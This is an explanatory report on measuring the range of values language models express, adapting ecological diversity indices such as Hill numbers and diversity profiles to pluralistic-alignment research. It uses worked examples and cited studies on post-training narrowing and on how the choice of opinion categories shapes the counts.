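# Measuring the diversity of values that language models express, with lessons from ecological indices

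## What is counted when a model's values are measured

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt one fragment of text at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. A researcher who asks a model the same question a hundred times may therefore get a hundred different answers. If the question is whether a city should close more streets to cars, some answers may favour the plan and others oppose it, and the researcher may want to know how wide the range is.

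Most people who try to measure the range of values a language model expresses work on pluralistic alignment, which is AI research on how one model can serve people who disagree. They usually reduce that range to a number. Ecologists have done the same with species for decades, and some of their formulas are already used to study language models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) traces a common measure of variety among models to ecology.

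### Expressed values

The values a language model expresses are a pattern in which considerations turn up over many samples, and how often. One answer tells a researcher little about this pattern, since the next sample may go the other way. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for interpretation more than facts. A language model then labelled every normative consideration that seemed to shape each reply, which gave 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" turned up in 23.4% of the conversations, while three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

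Huang and colleagues judge values from what an observer can see in the replies and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. An experiment in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) is a good reason for that restraint. The researchers gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a standard psychological questionnaire on personal values, and put a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre before each question. The choice of genre significantly shifted the scores on nine of the ten values, even though jazz or reggae should have no bearing on how much someone cares about tradition or security. The researchers concluded that it is a mistake to treat a model as an individual with fixed values.

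Others think a model's answers reflect something more stable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" and reports finding a core of this kind in advanced models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity, a degree of belief, from a model's outputs and tested whether it helps predict the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, they found "belief" a useful description. This is some evidence against dismissing talk of underlying values altogether, though the result for values could differ from the result for beliefs. A diversity index is calculated only from a tally of answers, so two models with the same tally get the same number whether or not stable values produced those answers.

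### Three kinds of pluralism

The result a researcher should want from the count depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separated three aims that earlier work had tended to conflate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with one question, "Should the city expand car-free streets?", and three positions on it: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access.

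Overton pluralism means covering the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic answer to the question about streets sets out all three positions.

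Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a view on request. For example, a user might tell the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the reply faithfully follows from that priority.

Distributional pluralism means matching the opinion shares of a named group of people, the reference population. Suppose 50% of a city's residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A distributionally pluralistic model, sampled many times, gives the three answers in about those proportions.

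A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. The Overton reply mentions keeping current access every time, whereas the distributional model gives that answer one time in five, and each of its replies may contain only one view. Sorensen and colleagues expected that the two aims might conflict. Each aim also requires people to make a decision. Overton pluralism requires them to decide which views fall within the window, and a poor choice produces false balance. Steerable pluralism requires them to decide which perspectives users may request. Distributional pluralism requires them to choose a population, and it is unclear which one to choose for a chatbot with users all over the world.

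None of the three is the same thing as variety. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can produce many different answers without covering the positions people hold, and that a concentrated set of answers may be entirely right where the reference population agrees. A high diversity score is therefore at most a piece of evidence about pluralism, because it describes only the spread of the model's own answers. Comparing that spread with the spread of human answers is a separate task with its own difficulties.

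### Why narrow answers matter

The simplest worry is that if many people get their information from a few models, and those models repeat only a small part of what there is to say, the rest becomes harder to find. Researchers call this knowledge collapse. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that leading models often give only a small, canonical subset of the many valid answers.

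A second worry is more technical, and I think less widely understood outside the field.

Developers commonly teach a model what people want by showing people several candidate replies, usually written by models, and recording which one they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the models never produce the religious reply, nobody can choose it, and the data will not show that anyone wanted it. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets contained any reply that leaned towards traditional values.

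*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) finds that earlier studies point to *post-training* as the cause more consistently than to any other factor. Post-training is the stage when developers tune a model's behaviour, after it has learned from a mass of text. In early work, Sorensen and colleagues measured how far the answers of Llama 2, a model from 2023, were from those of Americans on survey questions, using a scale where 0 means identical distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the distance rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after it.

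The evidence for a decline is mixed. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 and found that the variety of factual claims in their answers had grown substantially, though every model still produced less variety than an ordinary web search.

### Individuals, species and shares

An ecologist surveying a wood records individual animals, sorts them into species and works out the fraction in each. A researcher measuring a language model's values records answers instead of animals and sorts them into views instead of species. A view is a category of opinion or value. If $n_i$ of $N$ answers fall under view $i$, the share of that view is $p_i = n_i/N$, and the shares add up to 1.

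Richness is the number of different views found, whatever their shares. Evenness is how equal the views' shares are. Ecologists generally define diversity as a combination of the two, and *The Concept of Evenness/Unevenness* quotes the ecologist Hurlbert for this definition. *Diversity analysis* notes that ecologists have still not agreed on how to measure evenness.

Richness alone can mislead. Although there are eight species of great ape, for many purposes there is effectively one, because 99.99% of all great apes are human (Leinster 2020, *Entropy and Diversity*).

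Views are harder to sort into types than birds are, because opinions have no established classification. Researchers who sort a model's answers are mostly in the same position as biologists who study microbes in the human gut. Only a fraction of those microbes have been classified, so biologists group DNA sequences into artificial species with clustering algorithms that Leinster calls "somewhat arbitrary". A prompt also brings out some views more readily than others, just as people counting woodland animals record the noisy and brightly coloured ones more often than the shy ones.

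### From a question to a number

Getting a diversity number from a model takes six steps. The study by Wright and colleagues illustrates nearly all of them. It concerns claims about the world, but the procedure for opinions and values is much the same.

1. Ask. The researcher picks the prompts. Wright and colleagues took 200 templates, such as a request for an essay on a topic, and applied each to 155 topics. A multiple-choice survey would have confined the models to the options on offer.
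2. Sample. The researcher draws a number of answers at some setting of randomness. Here the total came to 1.7 million responses.
3. Sort into views. Someone, or more often another model, decides which answers belong together. Wright and colleagues split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims that imply each other. The grouping can be much coarser. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), researchers merged the 3,307 values from the earlier Claude study by hand into 339.
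4. Weight by share. The researcher decides how much a view counts if it turns up once in a hundred answers. In a plain count of views it counts as much as the commonest one. Wright and colleagues rejected the plain count for this reason and used an effective number, which the next section explains.
5. Weight by similarity. "Expand car-free streets broadly" and "expand them with exemptions" are closer to each other than either is to "keep current access", and an index can take this into account. Wright and colleagues left this step out, which amounts to treating any two groups of claims as completely different.
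6. Compare. A number like 40 means little alone. The comparison may be with another model, an older version, a human population or, as in this study, the top 40 pages of a Google search.

Every step of the measurement involves a choice, including whether to leave it out, so two careful teams could study the same model and publish different numbers without either making an error. Readers also cannot tell from a single score which perspectives are missing, according to *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026).

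### Two models

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Two models each answer the question about car-free streets 100 times, and a researcher sorts the answers by the view they express.

| View | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expand car-free streets broadly | 80 | 50 |
| Expand them with exemptions | 5 | 0 |
| Keep current access | 5 | 50 |
| Reopen some car-free streets to cars | 5 | 0 |
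| Let each neighbourhood decide | 5 | 0 |

Model A has one dominant view and a tail of four rare ones. Model B has two views with equal shares.

Researchers have recently disagreed over which of these shapes real models show. In their 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the responses formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, which is roughly the shape of model B. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put a nearly identical prompt to 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, with dozens of rarer images after that. (The percentages add up to more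 than 100 because some responses offered several metaphors.) This looks much more like model A, but most of the tail comes from five models that tended to offer several metaphors per response. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the tail mostly disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on the shape of the distribution. If a model already produces rare alternatives, a better prompt may bring out more of them, but a model that produces only two ideas would need retraining. The claim about retraining seems too strong, since a view that never appears under one prompt may still appear under another. But they did find that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity.

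Of the two invented models, Model A has greater richness, with five views against two, but Model B has greater evenness, since its two shares are exactly equal. If a single index is used, which model counts as more diverse depends on how that index weights richness and evenness.

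## Turning shares of answers into an effective number of views

Ecologists have three standard methods for summarizing a list of shares as a single number, and these methods give conflicting results for models A and B.

The simplest of the three indices is richness, the number of types, which is 5 for model A and 2 for model B. According to *Ecological Diversity* (2018), a review of the mathematics behind these indices, counting types assumes that a classification exists and that all types are equally distinct. The other two indices rest on the same assumptions.

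Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is how uncertain someone would be about which view the next answer will express. The formula is $H = -\sum p_i \ln p_i$. Entropy is 0 if every answer expresses the same view and reaches its maximum of $\ln S$ if $S$ views have equal shares. Model A scores 0.78 and model B scores 0.69.

The Gini–Simpson index, $1 - \sum p_i^2$, is the probability that two answers picked at random express different views. For model A the squared shares add up to $0.80^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.65$, so the index is 0.35. For model B it is 0.50.

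Richness and entropy therefore rank A first, while Gini–Simpson ranks B first. It is also hard to tell from these figures how far apart the models are, because richness is a number of views, entropy is an amount of information and Gini–Simpson is a probability.

### Why the raw values mislead

Suppose a model expresses ten views equally often, and its successor expresses those ten and ten more, all equally often. Most people would say that the variety has doubled, but the Gini–Simpson index rises only about 6%, from 0.90 to 0.95. The index can never reach 1, so even a thousand equally common views would score only 0.999. Entropy rises more, from 2.30 to 3.00, but that is still only about 30%.

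The reverse case is more worrying. If an update eliminated ten of the twenty views, the Gini–Simpson index would fall by only about 5%, and a developer might reasonably decide not to investigate such a small drop.

In *Entropy and diversity* (Jost 2006), an article with the same title as Leinster's book, the ecologist Lou Jost argued against reading raw indices as diversities. Jost compares an index to the radius of a sphere. The radius is related to the volume, but using it in place of the volume in an engineering equation gives dangerously wrong results.

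One of Jost's examples has 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and another 50 in Indonesia, with no species shared between them. Ecologists often measure the similarity of two communities by dividing the diversity of the average community by the diversity of both pooled together. With richness this gives 50/100, or 0.5, the lowest value possible for two communities of equal weight. Entropy gives 0.85, and the Gini–Simpson index gives 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, so two places with no shared species look nearly identical. Two language models with no views in common could likewise look 99% alike.

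These indices lack a property called the replication principle. If $n$ groups of equal size have the same pattern of shares but no types in common, the diversity of the pooled groups should be $n$ times that of one group. Hill, the ecologist who introduced the numbers described below, stated the case of $n = 2$ as a "doubling" property. If an ecologist splits every species into equal numbers of males and females and counts the sexes as separate species, the diversity should double. A researcher could do the same to model A by splitting each view according to the reason given for it, such as health or cost.

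Richness passes this test, but entropy and Gini–Simpson do not. Each doubling adds about 0.69 to entropy, whatever the starting point, and halves the distance between Gini–Simpson and 1.

### Hill numbers

Jost's remedy is to convert the index value into an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would produce that value. If $D$ views each have a share of $1/D$, the Gini–Simpson index is $1 - 1/D$. Model A scored 0.35, so $1 - 1/D = 0.35$ and $D = 1/0.65 = 1.54$. By this measure, model A has about as much variety as a model with one and a half equally common views. The same procedure works for entropy. The entropy of $D$ equally common views is $\ln D$, and model A's entropy is 0.778, so $D = e^{0.778} = 2.18$.

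The general formula is older than Jost's article. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index all belong to one continuum of measures. Each estimates an effective number of species, and they differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer ones. The Hill number of order $q$ is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

where the sum runs over the views with a share above zero. The higher the order $q$, the less the rare views count.

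Leinster interprets a Hill number as the average rarity across all the answers, where the rarity of a view is $1/p_i$. In model A, the dominant view has a rarity of $1/0.80 = 1.25$ and each of the other four has a rarity of $1/0.05 = 20$. The order of the Hill number determines which kind of average to take.

- At $q = 0$ it is the ordinary arithmetic mean. For model A, 80% of the answers have rarity 1.25 and 20% have rarity 20, so the mean is $0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 20 = 5$. This is always the same as richness.
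- At $q = 1$ the exponent in the formula would require dividing by zero, but as $q$ gets closer to 1 the result approaches a limit, $e^H$, the exponential of Shannon entropy. This is the geometric mean of the rarities: $1.25^{0.8} \times 20^{0.2} = 2.18$.
- At $q = 2$ it is the harmonic mean, which works out as $1/\sum p_i^2$. For model A that is $1/0.65 = 1.54$. Ecologists call it the inverse Simpson concentration. It is also the average number of random pairs of answers a researcher would have to draw to get a pair that agree.
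- At $q = \infty$ only the smallest rarity counts, so the result is 1 divided by the largest share, or 1.25 for model A. Ecologists know this as the Berger–Parker index.

Hill numbers of every order obey the replication principle. For instance, if a researcher splits each of model A's views into two views with equal shares, its four Hill numbers double from 5, 2.18, 1.54 and 1.25 to 10, 4.35, 3.08 and 2.50.

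Jost adds that the effective number depends only on the order $q$ and the shares. The Gini–Simpson index, the Simpson concentration $\sum p_i^2$ and its reciprocal all convert to the same effective number for a given community, because all three depend only on $\sum p_i^2$. Converting indices to effective numbers therefore removes much of the apparent disagreement between them, and the rest comes from differences in $q$.

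### The two models at each order

| Order $q$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 2 |
| ∞ | 1.25 | 2 |

Model B scores 2 at every order because both of its views have a rarity of 2, so any average of them is 2. Model A's score falls as $q$ rises because its rarities are unequal, and the ranking reverses at about $q = 1.15$. From the same 200 answers, a team that publishes the exponential of entropy ($q = 1$) will therefore find A slightly more diverse, while a team that publishes the inverse Simpson concentration ($q = 2$) will find B more diverse.

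The result at $q = 1$ is also fragile. If one answer from each of model A's four rare views had gone to the dominant view instead, the shares would be 84% for the dominant view and 4% for each rare view. Model A's score would then drop to 1.94, below model B's, although its richness would still be 5.

### What Leinster's theorem proves

Leinster proved a theorem that limits how much inventing a better index can help, at least for indices calculated from shares alone. The theorem starts from six conditions.

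1. The order in which the views are listed makes no difference.
2. Adding a view that no answer expresses makes no difference.
3. A tiny change in the shares of the views already present changes the result only slightly.
4. A collection with only one view scores 1.
5. The replication principle holds.
6. Suppose the answers fall into groups with no views in common. If the contents of one group are replaced with contents that are at least as diverse, and the group keeps its size, the total must not go down.

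All Hill numbers meet the six conditions, and no other index does. These include Hill numbers of negative order, which give extra weight to rare views and can be higher for uneven shares than for equal ones. Leinster excludes negative orders by also requiring that, for a given number of views, no set of shares scores higher than equal shares.

The sixth condition is the least familiar on the list, and it rules out indices that the other five allow. One such index is the average of richness and the Hill number of order 2, which a researcher might use if unable to choose between them. This index scores model A at 3.27 and a model with four equally common views at 4. If each model's answers are pooled with an equal number of answers that all express one further view, the pool containing model A scores 4.21 and the pool containing the evenly divided model scores 4.10. Replacing model A with a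 model that scores as more diverse therefore lowers the pool's diversity score.

The conditions seem reasonable to me as requirements on a measure of variety, but the theorem has two limits that matter for work on values. It does not determine which order of Hill number to use, and it models a collection only as a list of shares. As a result, Hill numbers implicitly treat all types as maximally different from each other, as van Dam (2019) points out in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*.

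Jost argues for order $q = 1$ because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency. Orders below 1 give disproportionate weight to rare species, and orders above 1 to common ones. Leinster holds that no single order is right and that scientists reasonably use different ones for different purposes. Jost also calls effective numbers "true diversities", a label that other ecologists have disputed.

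For language models the permissive position seems more useful. Low orders suit someone who wants to know whether a minority's opinion ever appears, because a view that turns up once in a hundred answers still counts. High orders are better for finding out what most users will actually read. The unweighted and weighted versions of the OvertonScore, a measure of how many human views a model's answers represent, differ in the same way. Some values of $q$ are still better than others. Orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity all have plain meanings, but an order such as 1.37 does not. *Beyond species-area curves* (Tung, Chave and Levin, 2026), an article on how diversity grows with the size of a region, repeats Hill's advice against such "peculiar" orders, because people should be able to interpret a summary number.

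### Diversity profiles

Political scientists call the Hill number of order 2 the effective number of parties, or the Laakso–Taagepera index, after the two researchers who introduced it in 1979. They calculate it from shares of votes or seats to measure how fragmented a party system is without letting many tiny parties dominate the count.

Two distributions can have the same diversity at one order and still differ greatly. Suppose one party in a parliament holds 55% of the seats, three hold 10% each and fifteen hold 1% each. In a second parliament, two parties hold 35% each and a third holds 30%. The effective number of parties (the Hill number of order 2) is 2.99 in both, yet only the first parliament has a party that can govern alone. Other orders distinguish the two. Richness is 19 in the first and 3 in the second, and the Hill number of order infinity is 1.82 in the first and 2.86 in the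 second.

The usual remedy is to calculate the Hill number at every order $q$ and plot the results against $q$ as a curve, which ecologists call a diversity profile. Leinster recommends it partly to guard against cherry-picking, since a scientist with dozens of indices to choose from may, consciously or not, pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. *Ecological Diversity* likewise recommends indices that researchers can convert to effective numbers and plot as profiles.

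Model B's profile is a horizontal line at 2, and a flat profile always means that the shares are equal. Model A's profile starts at 5, falls steeply and then levels off towards 1.25. The steep fall at the left shows that most of its views are rare. The profile of the great apes is an extreme case, dropping from 8 at $q = 0$ to almost exactly 1 at nearly every other order.

A diversity profile never rises as the order increases. Tung and colleagues explain that Hill connected this with the inequality that the arithmetic mean of a set of positive numbers is never smaller than the geometric mean, which is never smaller than the harmonic mean. This inequality covers orders 0, 1 and 2, and a more general version covers the rest.

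If one model's profile lies entirely above another's, the first model is more diverse at every order $q$. If the profiles cross, as those of A and B do, the ranking depends on $q$. Crossings are common in practice. Leinster examined published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, and the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for language models, but the disagreement over whether they produce two main ideas or one idea and a long tail suggests that their profiles would cross too. The profiles show at which order the ranking changes. Whether the orders on one side of that point matter more depends on why the researcher cares about rare views.

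A profile also leaves out which view is which, and for research on values this may be the bigger gap. Leinster proves that two collections with the same profile must have the same shares, though possibly under different labels, so a profile loses no other information about the shares. Suppose a third model gave "keep current access" 80 times in 100 and each of the other four views 5 times. Its profile would be identical to model A's at every order, although the two models lean in opposite directions. An ecologist comparing two woods may sometimes not need to know which species is dominant, but the difference between these two models would matter to a city resident who opposes car-free streets.

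### What language researchers use

Profiles and Hill numbers are still uncommon in research on language. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 308 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, published between January 2019 and July 2024 in the field's main online archive. Of the 269 relevant papers, only 188 measured diversity. They used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and some of those names referred to several measures. The papers rarely justified their choice of measure.

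To bring some order to this, Estève and colleagues used a scheme by Andy Stirling, who studied diversity across several disciplines and divided it into three parts. Variety and balance are what ecologists call richness and evenness, as van Dam notes, while disparity is how different the categories are from each other. More than 40 of the measures, found in 167 papers, fitted the scheme. Another 42 measures, found in 88 papers, did not. (Many papers used more than one measure, so the figures overlap.)

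Plain counts of categories were the most common measure, appearing in 78 papers. Average distances between pairs of items appeared in 52, and type–token ratios in 43. A type–token ratio, which falls outside Stirling's scheme, is the number of different items divided by the total number of items, such as different words divided by all words. Entropy and related measures appeared in 21 papers, and measures of balance alone in only 3. No measure combined disparity with variety or balance, though ecologists have several that do.

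The surveyed papers counted words, languages and genres far more often than opinions, and the survey stops before the recent growth in work on pluralism. It is still good evidence about the field's habits, which matter here because people who begin to measure a model's opinions tend to use the tools their field already has.

Many of those tools come with an order attached, whether or not the researcher thought about it.

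| Measure | Order $q$ | How to get the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different views | 0 | It already is one |
| Type–token ratio | 0 | Multiply by the number of answers |
| Shannon entropy, $H$ | 1 | $e^H$ |
| Gini–Simpson index, $G$ | 2 | $1/(1-G)$ |
| Simpson concentration or Herfindahl–Hirschman index, $C$ | 2 | $1/C$ |
| Share of the commonest view, $m$ | ∞ | $1/m$ |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index in this table is an economists' measure of how far a few large firms dominate a market. Estève and colleagues group it with Shannon entropy, Simpson's index and the Gini index, which is sensible for their purpose because they all combine variety with balance. But this group includes measures of order 1 and of order 2, and the ranking of models A and B reverses between those orders. Two papers that both report "an entropy-type measure" could therefore rank the same pair of models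 differently.

One member of the family, Sem-Ent, comes close to what someone studying values would want. It groups a model's responses into clusters by meaning and takes the entropy of the clusters, which makes it a measure of order 1. Estève and colleagues report that it matched people's judgments of how diverse a set of answers was more closely than earlier measures did.

The table omits average pairwise distance because it depends on how the researcher defines distance. In the simplest case, two answers are at distance 1 if they express different views and 0 if they express the same one. The average over all pairs is then the share of pairs that disagree, which is the Gini–Simpson index apart from a small correction for sample size. Averaging this way in effect chooses order 2. A view that appears in one answer out of a hundred is involved in only 2% of the pairs, so removing it would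 hardly change the average. Most studies instead use graded distances, such as those based on how many phrases two texts share, but the rare answer is still in only 2% of the pairs.

Estève and colleagues think the field is roughly where ecology was in 1971, when Hurlbert complained that species diversity had been defined in so many incompatible ways that it had become a "nonconcept". They suggest Hill numbers and profiles as one source of ideas for fixing this problem.

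Readers can convert a published Gini–Simpson index into an effective number of views at order 2. For example, an index of 0.35 for a model's answers to a prompt means 1.54 effective views. To calculate the value at order 0 or order 1, readers need the shares themselves, because many different sets of shares produce the same value at order 2.

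## How the choice of categories changes the count

Every index in the last section is calculated from the share of answers that express each view, so someone has to list the views first. The five views about car-free streets are one way to sort the answers. Any other list, good or bad, can be used in the same formulas.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose a researcher rereads model B's 50 answers in favour of keeping current access. Half stress deliveries to shops, and half stress residents who cannot walk far. If the researcher counts these as two views, the shares change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

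| Order $q$ | Two views | Three views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| ∞ | 2 | 2 |

The model's answers have not changed, but its effective number has risen by 41% at order 1 and by 33% at order 2. At order 1, splitting a view with share $p$ into equal halves multiplies the effective number by $2^p$. Splitting model A's dominant view would therefore raise its effective number from 2.18 to 3.79, while splitting one of its rare views would raise it only to 2.25. How finely to divide the most common view is usually the decision that matters most at this order.

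Splitting every view into two equal halves doubles both models' scores, so it doesn't distort the comparison. But when a list is finer in some places than in others, a single merger can reverse a ranking. Merging "expand broadly" and "expand with exemptions" lowers model A's effective number at order 1 from 2.18 to 1.80, while model B's stays at 2, so B now ranks higher. Both lists are defensible. A city planner would probably want the longer one, while someone who only wants to know which side the model takes would want the shorter one.

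### Ready-made lists

The easiest source of categories is a survey question with fixed options, because the model's answers can be counted without sorting them first. However, the count leaves out any view that is not among the options.

A middle option causes a subtler problem, because it groups answers that mean different things. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which people chose the middle to express moderate agreement, to say they were undecided, or to avoid revealing what they thought. The 2025 study concerned polarising topics, so its researchers left out the middle category and allowed refusals instead.

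Value schemes from psychology and sociology use a theory's categories to label free text or questionnaire answers. Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten types in its best-known version, such as achievement and benevolence. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a handful of kinds, including care, fairness and loyalty. The cultural map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel has two continuous axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, so a researcher has to divide them into categories before counting.

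These schemes make studies comparable, but studies that use them can only find values the theory contains. The schemes also don't settle how narrow the categories should be. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) arranged Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, and lists of duties and rights as hierarchies, with broad categories that branch into narrower ones. Seven language models voted on where each text belonged at each level. If a majority chose "neutral", the text went no further down. Such a hierarchy has few categories at the top and many at the bottom, so the count depends on which level is used.

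A panel of judges is a sensible precaution, because models disagree about which values a text expresses, and a single judge would not reveal this. For each of Schwartz's values, Kim and colleagues had several models score 10,000 texts on a scale from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, the scores differed in sign, meaning that one model scored the text as supporting the value and another scored it as opposing it. When the models ranked texts against each other instead of scoring them one by one, the figure fell to 29%.

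### Lists made from the answers

Researchers who do not want to impose a theory can build the categories from the answers themselves. One common method uses a language model to judge whether two answers imply each other (mutual entailment) and puts them in the same category if they do. The algorithm in *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) checks every pair, links the pairs that pass in both directions, and makes each connected group a category. Its weakness is chaining, in which two answers that differ can end up in the same category because both match a third.

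Wright and colleagues had 70 million claims, too many to check every pair, so they compared each claim only with the most similar ones. They added a claim to a cluster if it matched at least one member, then used a second algorithm to break up large clusters. A language model judge gave the clusters an average rating of 4.17 out of 5 and put the rate of claims wrongly left out at 13.79%. A claim left out of its proper cluster goes into another category, often a new one, so these errors tend to inflate the count.

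Mutual entailment is also a strict test. It counts "expand car-free streets" and "expand car-free streets because they reduce pollution" as different views, since the first does not imply the second. A model whose answers include more reasons may therefore appear to express more views.

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that language models split opinions too finely. It took opinions from the debate site Kialo, had a language model reword each one in several ways, and combined the rewordings into paragraphs. Twelve models, all fairly old by now, then counted the distinct opinions in each paragraph. The best model was right 36.2% of the time. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high and 24.6% too low.

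People did only a little better, matching the reference count 44% of the time and missing it by about one opinion on average. Better models may well stop counting a new phrasing as a new opinion, but the human result suggests that the boundaries between opinions are partly a matter of convention. Broader categories are easier to agree on. When people matched a reworded argument to its source, they picked the exact opinion 90.6% of the time and the correct side of the debate 94.3% of the time. For one of the models, the figures were 66.0% and 89.4%.

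Another method uses embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings lie close together. The researcher chooses a maximum distance or a minimum group size, and an algorithm groups the texts into clusters. This is fast and needs no theory, but the number of clusters depends heavily on that choice. Embeddings can also capture the subject of a text better than its stance, so "expand car-free streets" may land next to "do not expand car-free streets".

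Richness can't be used to decide when to stop splitting categories, because every split raises it. Chambon and Fraix-Burnet (2025), in *The Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index as a Criterion for Sub-Clustering*, faced this problem when clustering the light spectra of galaxies, which, like values, have no natural species. They kept splitting the most varied cluster until the split no longer improved an index that discounts similar clusters. But one of their rules depends on whether the count has risen by more than 30%, a threshold they had to choose by judgment.

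### Forty-eight climate topics

Many researchers combine these methods and then correct the result by hand. *Narrowing the Horizon* is worth examining closely because it documents each step and lists the resulting categories.

Three researchers at King's College London asked 29 models how to deal with climate change. They took three models from each of eight families: a base model (one without post-training), a post-trained model of similar size and a larger post-trained one. The other five were ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and four cheap, fast models from leading developers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers combined four adjectives, four nouns and four goals into 64 prompts with roughly the same meaning, such as a request to describe "the best concrete solution" to the climate crisis in a sentence. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each model, for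 a total of 92,800.

They then built the categories as follows.

1. A language model extracted key terms from the answers. On 195 answers that the researchers had annotated themselves, it found 94% of the terms. The full set came to 95,568 different terms.
2. An algorithm clustered the embeddings of 12,000 randomly chosen terms, with a minimum cluster size of 50.
3. The researchers merged, split and named the clusters by hand, which left 48 topics.
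4. Each remaining term went to a topic if at least 30% of its 20 nearest neighbours belonged to that topic. The researchers discarded the 2.5% of terms that found no home.
5. In a blind check of about ten terms per topic, the researchers' own labels agreed with the automatic ones 88% of the time.

Post-training promoted renewable energy most clearly. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times higher for the large post-trained models than for the small base models. Post-training also suppressed "socio-political approaches" and "alternative economic systems", and cut the odds of mentioning nuclear energy to about a seventh. The four models from leading developers mostly followed the same pattern, though they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the other post-trained models. Asking them to brainstorm 15 ideas before answering brought back some of the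 lost topics, but only to a limited extent. ClimateGPT stayed closest to the base models.

A second run on poverty and homelessness, with 16 models and 64 topics, showed a similar narrowing. Post-training promoted universal basic income and retraining, and suppressed reform of landlordship and pensions.

The printed lists also show how hard it is to keep categories clean. In the poverty study, "universal basic income" and "ubi" are separate topics, although "ubi" is the abbreviation. In the climate study, "reduce emissions" and "reduce greenhouse gas emissions" fall under different topics. The researchers filed "buy less plastic" under individual action, while the automatic step filed it under degrowth. "Green finance" is a typical term of the topic "alternative economic systems", despite that topic's radical-sounding name. Another topic covers materials such as low-carbon concrete and fly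 ash, probably because every prompt asked for a "concrete" solution and some models, including one that recommended a reinforced concrete structure, took the word to mean the building material.

These flaws would distort a count of topics, but they affect the study's results less. The study measures overall narrowing by the average distance between key terms, which does not use the 48 topics. It also estimates the effect of post-training separately for each topic, so splitting basic income into two topics does not change the result for landlordship. The flaws matter more for the interpretation, because the conclusion that models avoid systemic change depends on what the researchers grouped under the labels for it.

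### Species and DNA sequences

Ecologists also have to choose their categories, because biologists have rival definitions of a species. Under the biological species concept, populations belong to one species if they can interbreed. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group of shared descent that biologists can reliably tell apart from others. According to *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, efforts to map the history of life have left out about half of the world's bird species, as counted by the second definition.

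Taxonomists who prefer broad units are called lumpers, and those who prefer narrow ones are called splitters. *Revisiting Papillomavirus Taxonomy* quotes a joke, recorded by George G. Simpson, that lumpers call a carnivore a cat if it is neither a dog nor a bear. The disagreement continues. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, on the international list of threatened species, found that bird specialists have accepted a common standard based on interbreeding, while groups working on mammals still use different concepts of species. The bird specialists' standard is a convention, and researchers who study opinions can hope for no more than a similar agreement.

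To count microbial species, biologists usually sequence one marker gene from everything in a sample, group sequences that are at least 97% identical, and treat each group as roughly one species. The threshold comes from an older laboratory technique for comparing DNA, and genome sequencing suggests it is too coarse.

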